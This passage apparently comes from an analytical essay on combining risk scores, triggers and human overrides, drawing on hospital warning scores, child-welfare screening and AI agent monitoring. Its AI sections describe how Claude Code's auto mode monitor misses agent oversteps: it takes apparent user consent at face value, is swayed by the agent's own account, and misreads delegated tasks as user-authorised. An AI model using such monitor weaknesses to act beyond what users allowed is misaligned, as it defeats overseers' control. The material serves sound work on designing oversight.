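The agent never chose "escalate", even when it contradicted a fairly confident score. Sharma then tried a rule that sends a case to a person when the agent disagrees with a score of at least 0.65 or at most 0.35. The rule picked out two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. Because the rule was designed on the same 60 cases, this result only suggests that an attempt to cancel a strong alarm may be a good reason for a person to look.

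### Consent as a cancelling fact

In Claude Code's auto mode, the user's consent is the most important fact that can cancel an alarm. The monitor first checks an action against the block rules, then against the listed exceptions, and finally against what the user asked for.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but failed at this last step, accepting apparent approval without checking whether that approval covered so much damage. Its instructions already require it to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to count "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction.

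Making the monitor ignore consent would avoid these errors but cause others. Anthropic tested a version that saw only the agent's commands and none of the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Another version saw more context than the standard one, including the agent's messages and the results of its commands. It was worse than the standard version at catching oversteps, perhaps because the agent's account of events influenced the monitor. More context can therefore make cancellation less reliable if much of it comes from the agent.

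The same problem arises when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent's instructions appear where a user's message normally would, so a monitor that looks only at that agent's session would classify everything as user-authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the monitor can still detect that an agent chose it.

### When people corrected a faulty score

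Some evidence on human overrides is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, the workers had a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home reached 18, investigation was the default, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to cancel it.

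A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later recalculated them, so they could compare the score each worker saw with the correct one. Most errors were small, but some moved a case across the threshold for a default investigation.

Workers were very good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have been investigated by default had about the same chance of being investigated even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. The visits that followed suggest the workers were right to be concerned. After investigations with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case more than half the time if the score was too low, compared with 15% of the time otherwise.

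Workers were less good at noticing when a score was too high. They investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones in most score bands, and less often only in the highest band. They cancelled wrong alarms somewhat more often than right ones, but still went ahead with 57% of the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as default investigations, compared with 66% of all cases marked that way.

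Needing a supervisor's approval may explain part of this difference. Workers may also have had good reasons, unrelated to the score, to drop a case, such as a recent investigation of the same family. The pattern still weakens the case for two-way overrides, because workers' judgement was most valuable when they added an investigation, which a one-way override would also have allowed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people should keep the power to override a score. They think these workers succeeded partly because they could hear the call and open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The fraud agent had no independent source of information, and a reviewer who sees only a suspicion score and a command may not have one either.

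### What a cancelling fact should show

A fact should cancel an alarm only if it concerns the action under review. A request to "clean up the PR" states a goal that an agent could reach in several ways, some of them destructive. An instruction to overwrite the history of a particular branch is specific enough. The fraud agent relied on a similarity to some other transaction, and NEWS2's second oxygen scale worked worst for patients who only had a diagnosis associated with the condition. Permission for one deletion also should not carry over to the next.

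Someone other than the person or program proposing to cancel an alarm should also be able to check the fact used to justify it. An X-ray can confirm a broken leg. A claim that a reading is usual for the patient can be checked if the notes contain readings from when the patient was well; otherwise it is only an opinion. An overseer can have software confirm that a backup exists before an agent deletes the original. This standard is stricter than the one for raising an alarm, where a nurse's unexplained unease is enough, because a mistaken alarm leads to an unnecessary visit, while a mistaken cancellation can lead to a death.

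Finally, the fact should not come from the agent under review, because its explanation may contain the same mistake as its command. The same applies to records that the agent can change. For example, auto mode makes an exception for installing software packages that the project already lists. A package's listing is good evidence if it was there when the agent started work, but not if the agent added it during the session.

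The higher the stakes, the stronger the cancelling fact must be. In the earlier example, where one action in 10,000 was dangerous, the odds that a blocked action was dangerous were about 1 to 48. If a review costs 20 dollars and the possible loss is 20,000 dollars, the overseer should skip the review only if the probability of harm is below 1 in 1,000. The cancelling fact then needs a likelihood ratio of about 1/21, meaning it must be about 21 times as common among harmless blocked actions as among dangerous ones. A clear and specific instruction from the user might meet that standard. If the possible loss is 20 million dollars, the ratio has to be about 1/21,000, and an overseer would need a huge number of past cases to show that any instruction is that reliable.

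Facts that reduce the possible loss are often easier to establish. If the database is a spare copy that would cost 500 dollars to rebuild, a 20-dollar review is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 1 in 25. The odds of 1 to 48 are already below that, so the agent can go ahead even though nobody has shown that the user wanted the deletion.

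## Rules for combining a score with a trigger

An overseer with both a score and a trigger needs a rule for deciding which cases to review. There are at least five such rules.

| Rule | Which cases get a review |
|---|---|
| Either-positive | Every case in which the score or the trigger fires |
| Both-positive | Only cases in which both fire |
| Shifting threshold | Cases whose score passes a threshold, which is lower when the trigger fires |
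| Ranking by likelihood ratio | Cases in order of how strongly the two signals together point to danger, until the reviewers run out of time |
| Triggered cases first | Every triggered case, starting with the highest score, and then the rest in order of score |

To compare the rules, suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions in a month, and 20 of them are dangerous. The monitor's suspicion score flags 80% of the dangerous actions and 0.5% of the harmless ones. A trigger, such as "this command deletes shared data", fires on 50% of the dangerous actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

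Assume for now that the two signals are independent within each class. Among dangerous actions, the trigger then fires just as often when the score misses as when it doesn't, and the same holds among harmless actions. On average, the simple rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Dangerous actions caught | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 16 | 5,016 |
| Trigger alone | 10 | 10,010 |
| Either-positive | 18 | 14,968 |
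| Both-positive | 8 | 58 |

Adding the trigger under an either-positive rule triples the workload and catches two more dangerous actions. A both-positive rule reduces the workload to almost nothing but misses 12 of the 20 dangerous actions.

Which of these is better depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) compared the options for two prostate cancer blood tests, also assuming independence. It held the benefits and harms of treatment fixed and varied the patient's chance of having cancer. Requiring both tests to be positive was best when that chance was between 12% and 27%, using one test alone was best from 27% to 44%, and accepting either positive test was best from 44% to 63%. Dangerous agent actions are far rarer than cancer was in any of these ranges, which favours requiring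 both signals to be positive unless a miss is vastly worse than a review.

Böttcher and Felder also point out that the order of the tests affects their cost but not their accuracy. Under a both-positive rule, the company can check the trigger first with a few lines of software, then run the monitor on only the 10,010 actions that set it off, instead of all one million. An either-positive rule saves little, because the monitor still has to score the 99% of actions that did not set off the trigger.

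### Ranking by likelihood ratio

The score and the trigger sort the million actions into four groups, each with its own likelihood ratio.

| What fires | Dangerous | Harmless | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an action is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8 | 50 | 8,000 | 1 in 7 |
| Score only | 8 | 4,950 | 81 | 1 in 620 |
| Trigger only | 2 | 9,950 | 10 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Neither | 2 | 985,030 | 0.1 | 1 in 490,000 |

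Because the signals are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. The score has a ratio of 160 when it fires (80% / 0.5%), and the trigger has a ratio of 50 (50% / 1%), so the combined ratio is 8,000 when both fire. When the trigger does not fire, its ratio is 50% / 99%, or about 0.5, so a high score without the trigger has a combined ratio of about 81.

The reviewers should work down the table. With time for 58 reviews, they look at the actions where both signals fired. With time for 1,000, they add 942 of the score-only group and catch between nine and ten dangerous actions. They finish that group after 5,016 reviews, having caught 16, and only then start on actions where the trigger fired alone. Each further dangerous action takes nearly 5,000 reviews to find.

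Both-positive, score alone and either-positive therefore amount to working through the same queue and stopping at different points. The trigger alone doesn't follow that queue's order, and its 10,010 reviews catch 10 dangerous actions, where the same number of reviews done in order would catch 17.

Under the expected-loss threshold, which groups are worth reviewing depends on how much a dangerous action would cost. If a review costs $20 and would stop the harm, the score-only group is worth reviewing when a dangerous action would cost more than about $12,400. The figure is about $100,000 for the trigger-only group and almost $10 million for actions that neither signal flagged.

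### Why no other order does better

If the overseer is willing to review only a fixed share of harmless cases, taking the cases with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest sensitivity of any rule that uses the same signals and stays within that limit. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.

Suppose a reviewer checks enough trigger-only actions to produce 1,000 false alarms, while some score-only actions go unreviewed. Those checks would find 0.2 dangerous actions on average. Checking score-only actions instead would find 1.6 for the same number of false alarms. Any rule that departs from the ranking can be improved by a swap like this.

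McIntosh and Pepe (2002), in *Combining several screening tests*, applied the lemma to cancer screening, where researchers have several markers and none is accurate enough alone. They define the risk score as the probability of disease given all the markers. An ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate as the threshold moves. They show that no other combination of the markers has a higher ROC curve than the risk score at any point. Ranking cases by risk gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio, because everyone starts with the same odds of disease.

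The proof does not assume how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so two overseers who disagree about that should still rank cases identically and differ only in how far down the ranking they go. If some dangerous actions would do much more damage than others, the overseer should instead rank by probability multiplied by loss.

In practice, nobody knows the true probabilities. McIntosh and Pepe recommend estimating them by regression on past cases. This gives suitable weights "at least in large samples", which a company with 20 dangerous actions a month doesn't have.

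### A threshold that shifts with context

The example treated the score as a yes or no, but most scores take many values, and an either-positive rule wastes that information. It sends every triggered action for review, including those with a suspicion score close to zero.

Suppose the monitor also has a lower threshold, which flags 95% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. The company could use the lower threshold when the trigger fires and the usual one when it doesn't. Assuming independence again, this is how the results compare:

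| Rule | Dangerous actions caught | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone, usual threshold | 16 | 5,016 |
| Shifting threshold | 17.5 | 5,468 |
| Either-positive | 18 | 14,968 |

The shifting threshold gets three-quarters of the benefit of the either-positive rule for about 450 extra reviews instead of nearly 10,000. The other 9,500 triggered actions have low scores and contain, on average, a total of 0.5 dangerous actions.

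The ranking determines the size of the shift. If the overseer escalates whenever the combined likelihood ratio reaches some value *k*, the score's own ratio must be at least *k* / 50 when the trigger fires and *k* / 0.5 when it doesn't. The required ratio is therefore about a hundred times lower when the trigger fires. An either-positive rule is the extreme case, in which a triggered action needs no evidence from the score. A both-positive rule is the opposite extreme, because no score is high enough without the trigger.

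A trigger can also shift the threshold because a mistake would do more damage, even if it isn't evidence that a mistake is more likely. Many triggers indicate both higher likelihood and greater damage, and the two factors multiply. If deleting shared data is 50 times as common among dangerous actions as among safe ones, and would do ten times the usual damage, an overseer has 500 times as much reason to review it as the score alone gives.

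### Reviewing triggered cases first

Putting every triggered case at the front of the queue is easy to explain to staff and guarantees that somebody sees those cases, but in the worked example it is a poor use of reviewers' time.

| Reviews | Caught when ranking by likelihood ratio | Caught when taking triggered cases first |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| 5,016 | 16 | 9 |
| 10,010 | 17 | 10 |
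| 14,968 | 18 | 18 |

Both queues begin with the actions that set off both signals. Reviewers who take triggered cases first then review nearly 10,000 low-scoring actions before they reach the eight dangerous actions that only the score flagged. They would see no difference between the queues if they could review only a few actions, or enough to cover both groups.

The order would be right if the trigger were the better signal, or if triggered cases took much less time to review. In this example, a reviewer would have to check a trigger-only action eight times as fast as a score-only one to make up for the lower chance of finding anything. Some triggers do save that much time, because the reviewer knows from the trigger where to look.

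*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated such a case. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food, and the states decide how much each household gets. From October 2027, a state whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits will have to pay at least 5% of its total benefit bill. A state could avoid this by having experienced staff check cases before money goes out, but no state has enough staff to check them all.

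The simulation compared three ways of choosing what to check. In the first, a statistical model trained on state audits from 2022 and 2023 ranked the 2024 cases by their risk of a payment error, but did not indicate where in the file the error might be. In the second, an AI system flagged specific discrepancies, such as wages that did not match a pay stub. In the third, which combined the two, reviewers checked all the flags in order of the case's risk score, then searched the unflagged cases in the same order.

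There was no actual AI system. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had recorded and assumed how an AI system and its reviewers would handle them:

| Assumption | Search guided by risk score | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes for each part of the file | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | Any in the part searched | Only those visible in the file, and 80% of these get a flag |
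| False alarms | Many cases have no error | One flag in five |

Some errors leave no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Labour cost 40 dollars an hour, and the federal government paid a quarter of that. The costs did not include building the AI system or the time spent correcting errors that staff had found.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, the combined method brought 26 below 6%. The risk score alone did so in 25, and the flags alone in 19. In the 25 where both the combined method and the risk score alone succeeded, the risk score alone cost about seven times as much as the combined method at the median.

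Better risk scores would not close that gap. Chohlas-Wood also tried a score that identified exactly which cases contained an error, and reviewing by that score alone still took three times as much effort as the combined method. Most of the advantage therefore comes from knowing where to look and from assuming that a flag takes half as long to check and leads to a correction more often. The ratio fell from about seven to 2.8 when ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%, and rose to 14 when those searches took 20 minutes instead of 10.

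The assumption that four flags in five are real never varied. At that rate, a reviewer spends about eight minutes on flags for every error corrected. If only one flag in five were real, the reviewer would spend about 31 minutes. Nobody has yet shown how accurate such flags would be on actual case files, and budgeting for a sevenfold saving would be unwise until somebody has.

The simulation also tested having reviewers follow the risk score throughout and use flags only as a guide within each case. This brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, but it generally cost more, because staff searched high-risk files for unknown errors before dealing with known discrepancies in other files. Taking flagged cases first makes sense when flags are this accurate, but not in the worked example, where the trigger is right about once in a thousand times.

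### What the score misses

The assumption that the score and the trigger are independent within each class is often wrong. Without it, an either-positive rule in the worked example could have a sensitivity anywhere from 80% to 100%. The score misses four of the 20 dangerous actions, and the trigger catches 10. Sensitivity stays at 80% if all 10 are among the 16 that the score already caught, and rises to 100% if they include all four misses.

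| | Independent | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught, either-positive | 18 | 16 | 20 |
| Dangerous actions caught, both-positive | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| False alarms, either-positive | 14,950 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| False alarms, both-positive | 50 | 5,000 | 0 |

The score and the trigger each have the same accuracy in every column. Whether the trigger is worth having depends on how often it fires on the dangerous actions that the score misses, which can't be worked out from each signal's own sensitivity.

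*A joint meta-analysis framework for the accuracy of two diagnostic tests* (Hudak, Welton and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which the independence assumption fails badly. On a second-trimester ultrasound, a short thigh bone and a short upper arm bone are both signs of Down syndrome, each with a sensitivity of about 35%. If they were independent, at least one would appear in 58% of affected pregnancies. The real figure is about 41%, because the two signs mostly appear in the same pregnancies. A doctor who already measures the thigh therefore gains about five percentage points of sensitivity by also measuring the arm, instead of the 22 expected under independence.

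In the same paper, two tests for strep throat are nearly independent. Together, a score based on the patient's symptoms and age and a rapid swab for streptococcus catch 96% of infections, while assuming independence would predict 97%. This is probably because the swab detects the bacteria directly, whereas the two bone measurements both depend on how the limbs are growing.

Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* that overlap between two signals can help or hurt, depending on the combining rule and on whether the signals overlap on dangerous cases or on false alarms. An either-positive rule works best when the signals catch different dangerous cases but raise the same false alarms, while a both-positive rule works best when they catch the same dangerous cases but raise different false alarms.

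Their breast-screening data show the second pattern. An AI system's scores and radiologists' assessments had a correlation of 0.40 on images with cancer and only 0.09 on images without. Radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76%. At one AI threshold, requiring both to flag an image gave a sensitivity of 62%, compared with the 55% expected if the two were independent. The false-positive rate fell from 23% to about 7%, close to what would be expected under independence. The sample had only 119 images with cancer, and the calculation assumed that radiologists would read images the same way after an AI system had screened them. The same correlations would make a rule that flags an image when either is positive less useful, because the AI system also tended to give low scores to the cancers that radiologists missed.

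Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, put the value of a second signal into a formula. They studied peer review, in which a language model rates ten aspects of a research paper and people have time to rate only a few of them. Under a linear model, the value of a person's rating on one aspect is

value = *b*² × *v*

where *v* is the variation in people's ratings that the model's ratings leave unexplained, and *b* is how strongly that leftover variation predicts the paper's final score. A language model that rates every paper one point too high leaves little unexplained, because a simple correction fixes it. One that gives every paper nearly the same rating leaves a great deal. Using human ratings for three aspects chosen this way predicted the final scores almost as well as using all ten. Choosing the aspects where the model and people disagreed most did substantially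 worse. The human ratings came from a language model's reading of old reviews, so the results are probably somewhat flattering.

A trigger should use information that the monitor doesn't have. If the monitor already reads the command and gives deletions a higher risk score, a trigger on the word "delete" adds little. A trigger based on whether anyone else is using the data is a better candidate, provided that the monitor doesn't have that information.

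### A second model as the second signal

Many systems use another language model as the second signal, and language models often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that rate, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong in about 60% of cases.

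Choosing the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer. But among the leading models Hossain and colleagues tested, the overlap was about the same within one company as between companies. It was far lower between a leading model and a small open one (a correlation of 0.07, compared with about 0.4). However, the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a panel that mixed the two kinds was slightly less accurate than the three best models on their own.

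*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested pairs in which a cheap classifier grades each piece of work and passes uncertain cases to a language model. The language models repeated 96% of one classifier's most confident errors, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, no pair with an ordinary-tier language model beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points. The pairs mainly saved money. Both studies concern the grading of text, so the overlap in errors may be larger or smaller when models are used to detect dangerous actions.

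The monitor in Claude Code's auto mode is a both-positive rule made from one model, since it blocks an action only if both of its passes flag it. Anthropic reports the error rates with and without the slower pass:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real oversteps missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

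The slower pass multiplied the strength of the evidence by about 19, although it reads the same input as the quick pass and only the last instruction differs. The quick pass alone has a likelihood ratio of about 11, and the two together have one of about 208. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, argues that such an arrangement is worthless: "Two prompts to the same underlying model are not a cascade". The second stage would have a likelihood ratio of 1 if it repeated the first stage's errors every time, but reasoning before answering evidently removed many of the errors that the quick pass made on the same text. The slower pass could not recover the 6.6% of oversteps that the quick pass had let through, because it never saw them.

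In the example of a million actions, the quick pass alone would block about 85,000 harmless actions and catch 18.7 of the 20 dangerous ones. Both passes together would block 4,000 harmless actions and catch 16.6 dangerous ones. The slower pass therefore avoids roughly 39,000 needless blocks for each dangerous action it wrongly clears.

That trade-off is worthwhile if a needless block does little harm and a dangerous action isn't catastrophic. In auto mode, a needless block usually leads to just one retry, since the agent looks for another way to do the task. But with the quick pass alone, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks per session after about 235 checked actions, compared with about 5,000 with both passes. Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

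On the real oversteps, the difference between 6.6% and 17% is only five or six cases. The miss rates also depend on which actions the testers choose. Researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich tested auto mode on 128 scenarios that varied the specificity of the user's request, the risk of the action and how much it could affect. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked and stopped 19.8% of those it should have allowed. With those figures, a block has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it is no evidence of danger. The scenarios were a stress test and the results cover the whole system, including any actions that never reached the monitor, so they don't describe everyday use. They do show that the ratio of 208 is specific to Anthropic's mix of cases.

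In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google researchers describe a different way to divide the work. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, scores each case first. Two thresholds define a middle band of scores, and only cases in that band go to a more expensive language model. Widening the band raises the cost. Unlike auto mode's quick pass, the probe can either clear or flag a case on its own, so the language model is used only for cases where a second check is most likely to change the result.

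### When a simple trigger is defensible

Ranking by likelihood ratio is the best rule in theory. The usual reason for using a simpler rule is that nobody can estimate how the score and the trigger vary together.

In the worked example, the crucial quantity is the share of the score's four misses that the trigger catches. Suppose the company reviewed all one million actions, found the four misses, and saw that the trigger had fired on two of them. The 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The review would have narrowed the range for the either-positive rule's sensitivity only from 80–100% to about 81–99%.

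Medicine has the same problem, even though its tests are much easier to study. Hudak and colleagues used 11 studies of the ultrasound signs. All 11 had measured both bones, but only five published the full results for the two signs together. Böttcher and Felder note that manufacturers usually report each test's performance separately, without reporting dependence between tests. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is an exception for AI monitors. Its cross-table shows that people caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the monitor allowed.

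An either-positive rule is attractive when the overlap is unknown because it can't lower sensitivity. The company can also find out in advance how much extra work the rule could create, because the trigger's false-positive rate is easy to measure on ordinary traffic without any dangerous examples. That rate limits the extra work to about 10,000 reviews. A fitted ranking could lower sensitivity. With so few dangerous cases in the data, the regression might by chance give the trigger too little weight, and actions that the either-positive rule would have sent to a reviewer would then drop to the bottom of the queue.

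The guarantee covers only sensitivity. The single-sign trigger in Portsmouth met it, but was a poor use of doctors' time because it increased escalations by 40% and detected outcomes by only 3%. A trigger chosen without joint data is therefore justified only if the stakes are high or there is good reason to think it covers something the score can't measure.

A trigger's results can also justify dropping it later. If a month's 9,952 trigger-only reviews find no dangerous actions, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 of those actions are dangerous. At 20 dollars a review, the trigger is then not worth keeping if a dangerous action would cause a loss below about 66,000 dollars. If the action could destroy a database worth 20 million dollars, reviews are worth their cost when more than 1 in a million of those actions are dangerous, so one month without finding any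 doesn't justify dropping the trigger.

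## Building context into the score itself

Context can also be an input to the score. NEWS2 partly works this way, since it adds points for supplemental oxygen and new confusion. Researchers have tried adding nurses' worry, earlier scores and age to hospital scores, and Anthropic has given its monitor more information about the user's project.

The main advantage is that past cases can determine how much each fact counts. Forster, McKeever and colleagues found in *Predicting Outcome in Acute Respiratory Admissions* that each extra NEWS2 point multiplied the odds of death within a day by 1.72 in respiratory patients. On that scale, a fact with a likelihood ratio of 5 is worth 3 points, because 1.72³ is about 5, and a fact with a ratio of 2 is worth about 1. The strong worry that Romero-Brufau and colleagues recorded at the Mayo Clinic, with a ratio of 17.8, would be worth about 5 points if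 it didn't overlap with the vital signs. A separate trigger can't make such distinctions, since it either forces a review or has no effect. If the weights are accurate, ranking cases by the combined score also makes the best possible use of its signals.

The disadvantage is that the rest of the score can outweigh a strong signal. Suppose a hospital gave a nurse's worry 3 points and called a doctor only at a total of 5. If the patient's vital signs were normal, the hospital wouldn't call a doctor even though the nurse was worried.

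Building context into the score also deprives the overseer of an independent check. Call workers in Allegheny County could tell when a faulty risk score was too low because they formed their own view of each case. If their view had been only an input to that score, the fault could have cancelled out their concern.

### Nurses' worry as an input

In *Nurses' 'worry' as predictor of deteriorating surgical ward patients*, Douw, Huisman-de Waal and colleagues (2016) turned the signs behind nurses' worry into a checklist of nine indicators. Nurses on three surgical wards of a Dutch teaching hospital filled in the checklist once a shift and whenever they felt worried. Of 3,522 patients, 102 (2.9%) died unexpectedly or had an unplanned admission to intensive care or a high-dependency unit.

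The study compared scores by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Inputs | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Worry alone | 0.81 |
| Nine indicators | 0.85 |
| Early warning score from vital signs | 0.86 |
| Indicators and worry | 0.87 |
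| Indicators and early warning score | 0.91 |

The indicators were about as good as the vital signs, and the two together were better than either. The early warning score put such a pair of patients in the wrong order about 14% of the time. Adding the indicators reduced this to 9%, evidently because nurses notice things that the vital signs don't show.

The gain may be smaller elsewhere, because the researchers estimated the weights of about ten inputs from only 102 events at one hospital. They also left out mentally incapacitated patients, who are among the least able to report their own symptoms. The outcome included admission to intensive care, which a worried nurse can help bring about.

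A small Belgian study shows how a signal can lose its influence in a combined model. In *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024), nurses rated 313 patients on nine signs, such as lethargy and a staring gaze. Ten of the patients had a serious event within 24 hours: death, an emergency resuscitation call or an unexpected move to intensive care. The nurses' scale flagged 31 patients, including nine of the ten. A National Early Warning Score (NEWS) of 5 or more flagged 11, including three of the ten.

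Taken alone, each NEWS point multiplied the odds of one of these events by 1.67. In a regression that also included the nurses' scale, the figure fell to 1.16 and was no longer statistically significant. Vital signs had little weight in that regression because the nurses' ratings already accounted for most of what vital signs could predict.

But an either-positive rule would have flagged only seven more patients than the nurses' scale alone, evidently including the one patient whose event the scale missed. Haegdorens and colleagues recommend this rule where staff are willing to assess more than seven patients to find one event. The combined model might not have flagged that patient on a high NEWS total alone. There were so few events, however, that the comparison depends on a single case.

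### The CONCERN trial

Filling in a worry scale takes time. The CONCERN Early Warning System instead infers nurses' concern from what they already record. Its developers trained a model on 217,166 hospital stays to predict deterioration within the next 24 hours.

In *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, Rossetti (2025) gives two examples of what the model is designed to detect. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires checks only every six. Or a nurse may withhold a dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is around 60 instead of the usual 90. NEWS2 gives 0 points for either pulse.

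Every hour, the model analyses the past day's records and rates the patient green, yellow or red. Doctors and nurses see the rating as an icon on the patient list when they log in, and can click on it to see the factors behind the rating. The system does not interrupt them or call anyone.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested it in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). They randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units either to show the icon or to continue as usual. In 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results, which cover 60,893 hospital stays.

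| Outcome | Icon shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Reported difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 | 265 | 35.6% lower risk |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 24.9% higher risk |
| Average stay | 157.9 hours | 172.7 hours | 11.2% shorter |

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in the risk of death runs from 22% to 47%. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 0.55% of patients died with the icon and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly. The figure for length of stay seems to be a mistake, since the fall from 172.7 to 157.9 hours and the trial's adjusted ratio of 0.914 both imply a reduction of 8.6%.

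The rise in transfers may be part of how the system saved lives, since patients who reach intensive care early have a better chance of recovering. A study that counted every transfer as a bad outcome would have treated this rise as harm. The extra transfers still need beds, and in *Machine learning unlocks a treasure trove of insights from nursing documentation*, Liu advises hospitals to expand intensive care before adopting such a system.

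The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, so a system that increases transfers could appear to reduce deaths. This counting rule can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the icon group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers, but it had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfer patients had later died, the group would have had 239 deaths, still well below 314.

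By chance, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units (12 versus nine), which have the sickest patients. The researchers adjusted for time in intensive care, which makes the 35.6% figure more trustworthy than the raw death rates. Patients often moved between units in different groups, so the researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

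The trial compared the score with usual care, so it can't separate the value of nurses' concern from the value of showing the whole team any good risk score. Rossetti and colleagues caution that both health systems were in cities in one part of the United States, that the pandemic delayed the trial at one of them by a year, and that nurses elsewhere may work differently.

Nurses might also change how they keep records once a model uses those records. For this reason, the original plan allowed for a new version of the model every three months, but a check partway through found no need for one. The problem could still develop over a longer period. If nurses come to rely on the icon and make fewer extra checks, the model will have less data to use.

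Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* lists several follow-up studies. One reproduced the modelling approach with data from 208 US hospitals, which supports its predictions but not the effect on deaths. In another, the risk of death fell more for patients whose main language was not English than for English speakers. This is encouraging because people who struggle with the language find it harder to use a phone line such as Martha's Rule. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) puts clinical data and nurse concern into one model, and Columbia's summary says that using both may be valuable.

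The hospitals kept their existing escalation policies in both groups, so the trial supports adding concern to a score alongside the other triggers, but it did not test removing those triggers.

### Earlier scores, age and oxygen

A score can also include context from a patient's recent history. Forster and colleagues added the highest NEWS2 total from the preceding 24 hours to the latest one. Among 7,487 respiratory admissions in Nottingham, this raised the area under the curve for predicting death within a day from 0.888 to 0.902, and in a later group of patients from 0.880 to 0.898. Replacing a threshold of 5 on the latest total with a threshold of 12 on the sum would have reduced escalations by 9.2% without lowering sensitivity. Staff could do the addition on paper. The study was retrospective and covered one hospital trust.

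The sum would not have triggered a review for the 68-year-old woman in the earlier example. Her total rose from 1 to 5 in six hours, but her sum would be only 6, half the threshold, and would reach only 10 if she stayed at 5 all day. A patient who had improved from 8 to 4 would have a sum of 12 and get a review. The sum works better on average because patients who were very ill yesterday are often still in danger, but a hospital that used it would have good reason to add a trigger for a sudden rise.

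Riccalton, Threlfall and colleagues (2025), in *Modifications to the National Early Warning Score 2*, looked for changes that would improve the score without giving staff more work. They found 12 studies, and in 11 of them the modified score was better than NEWS2 at predicting at least one outcome. All three studies of trends reported an improvement. The three studies that replaced the flat 2 points for oxygen with points that depend on how much oxygen the patient needs also all reported an improvement. However, Forster and colleagues found no significant gain from this change in their patients.

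In one study, adding age to the score improved the prediction of death in hospital but not of admission to intensive care. Because age doesn't change during a stay, giving points for it has the same effect as lowering the threshold for older patients. If everyone over 80 got 2 extra points, a threshold of 5 would become 3 for them.

These results probably make the changes look better than they are. Researchers with large datasets can try many variables and publish the ones that work, a risk that Riccalton and colleagues acknowledge. The review also did not assess the quality of the studies. Only half of the studies used the outcomes that NEWS2 was designed to predict, and none, unlike the CONCERN trial, tested whether patients did better because of the changes.

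### Runtime context for AI agents

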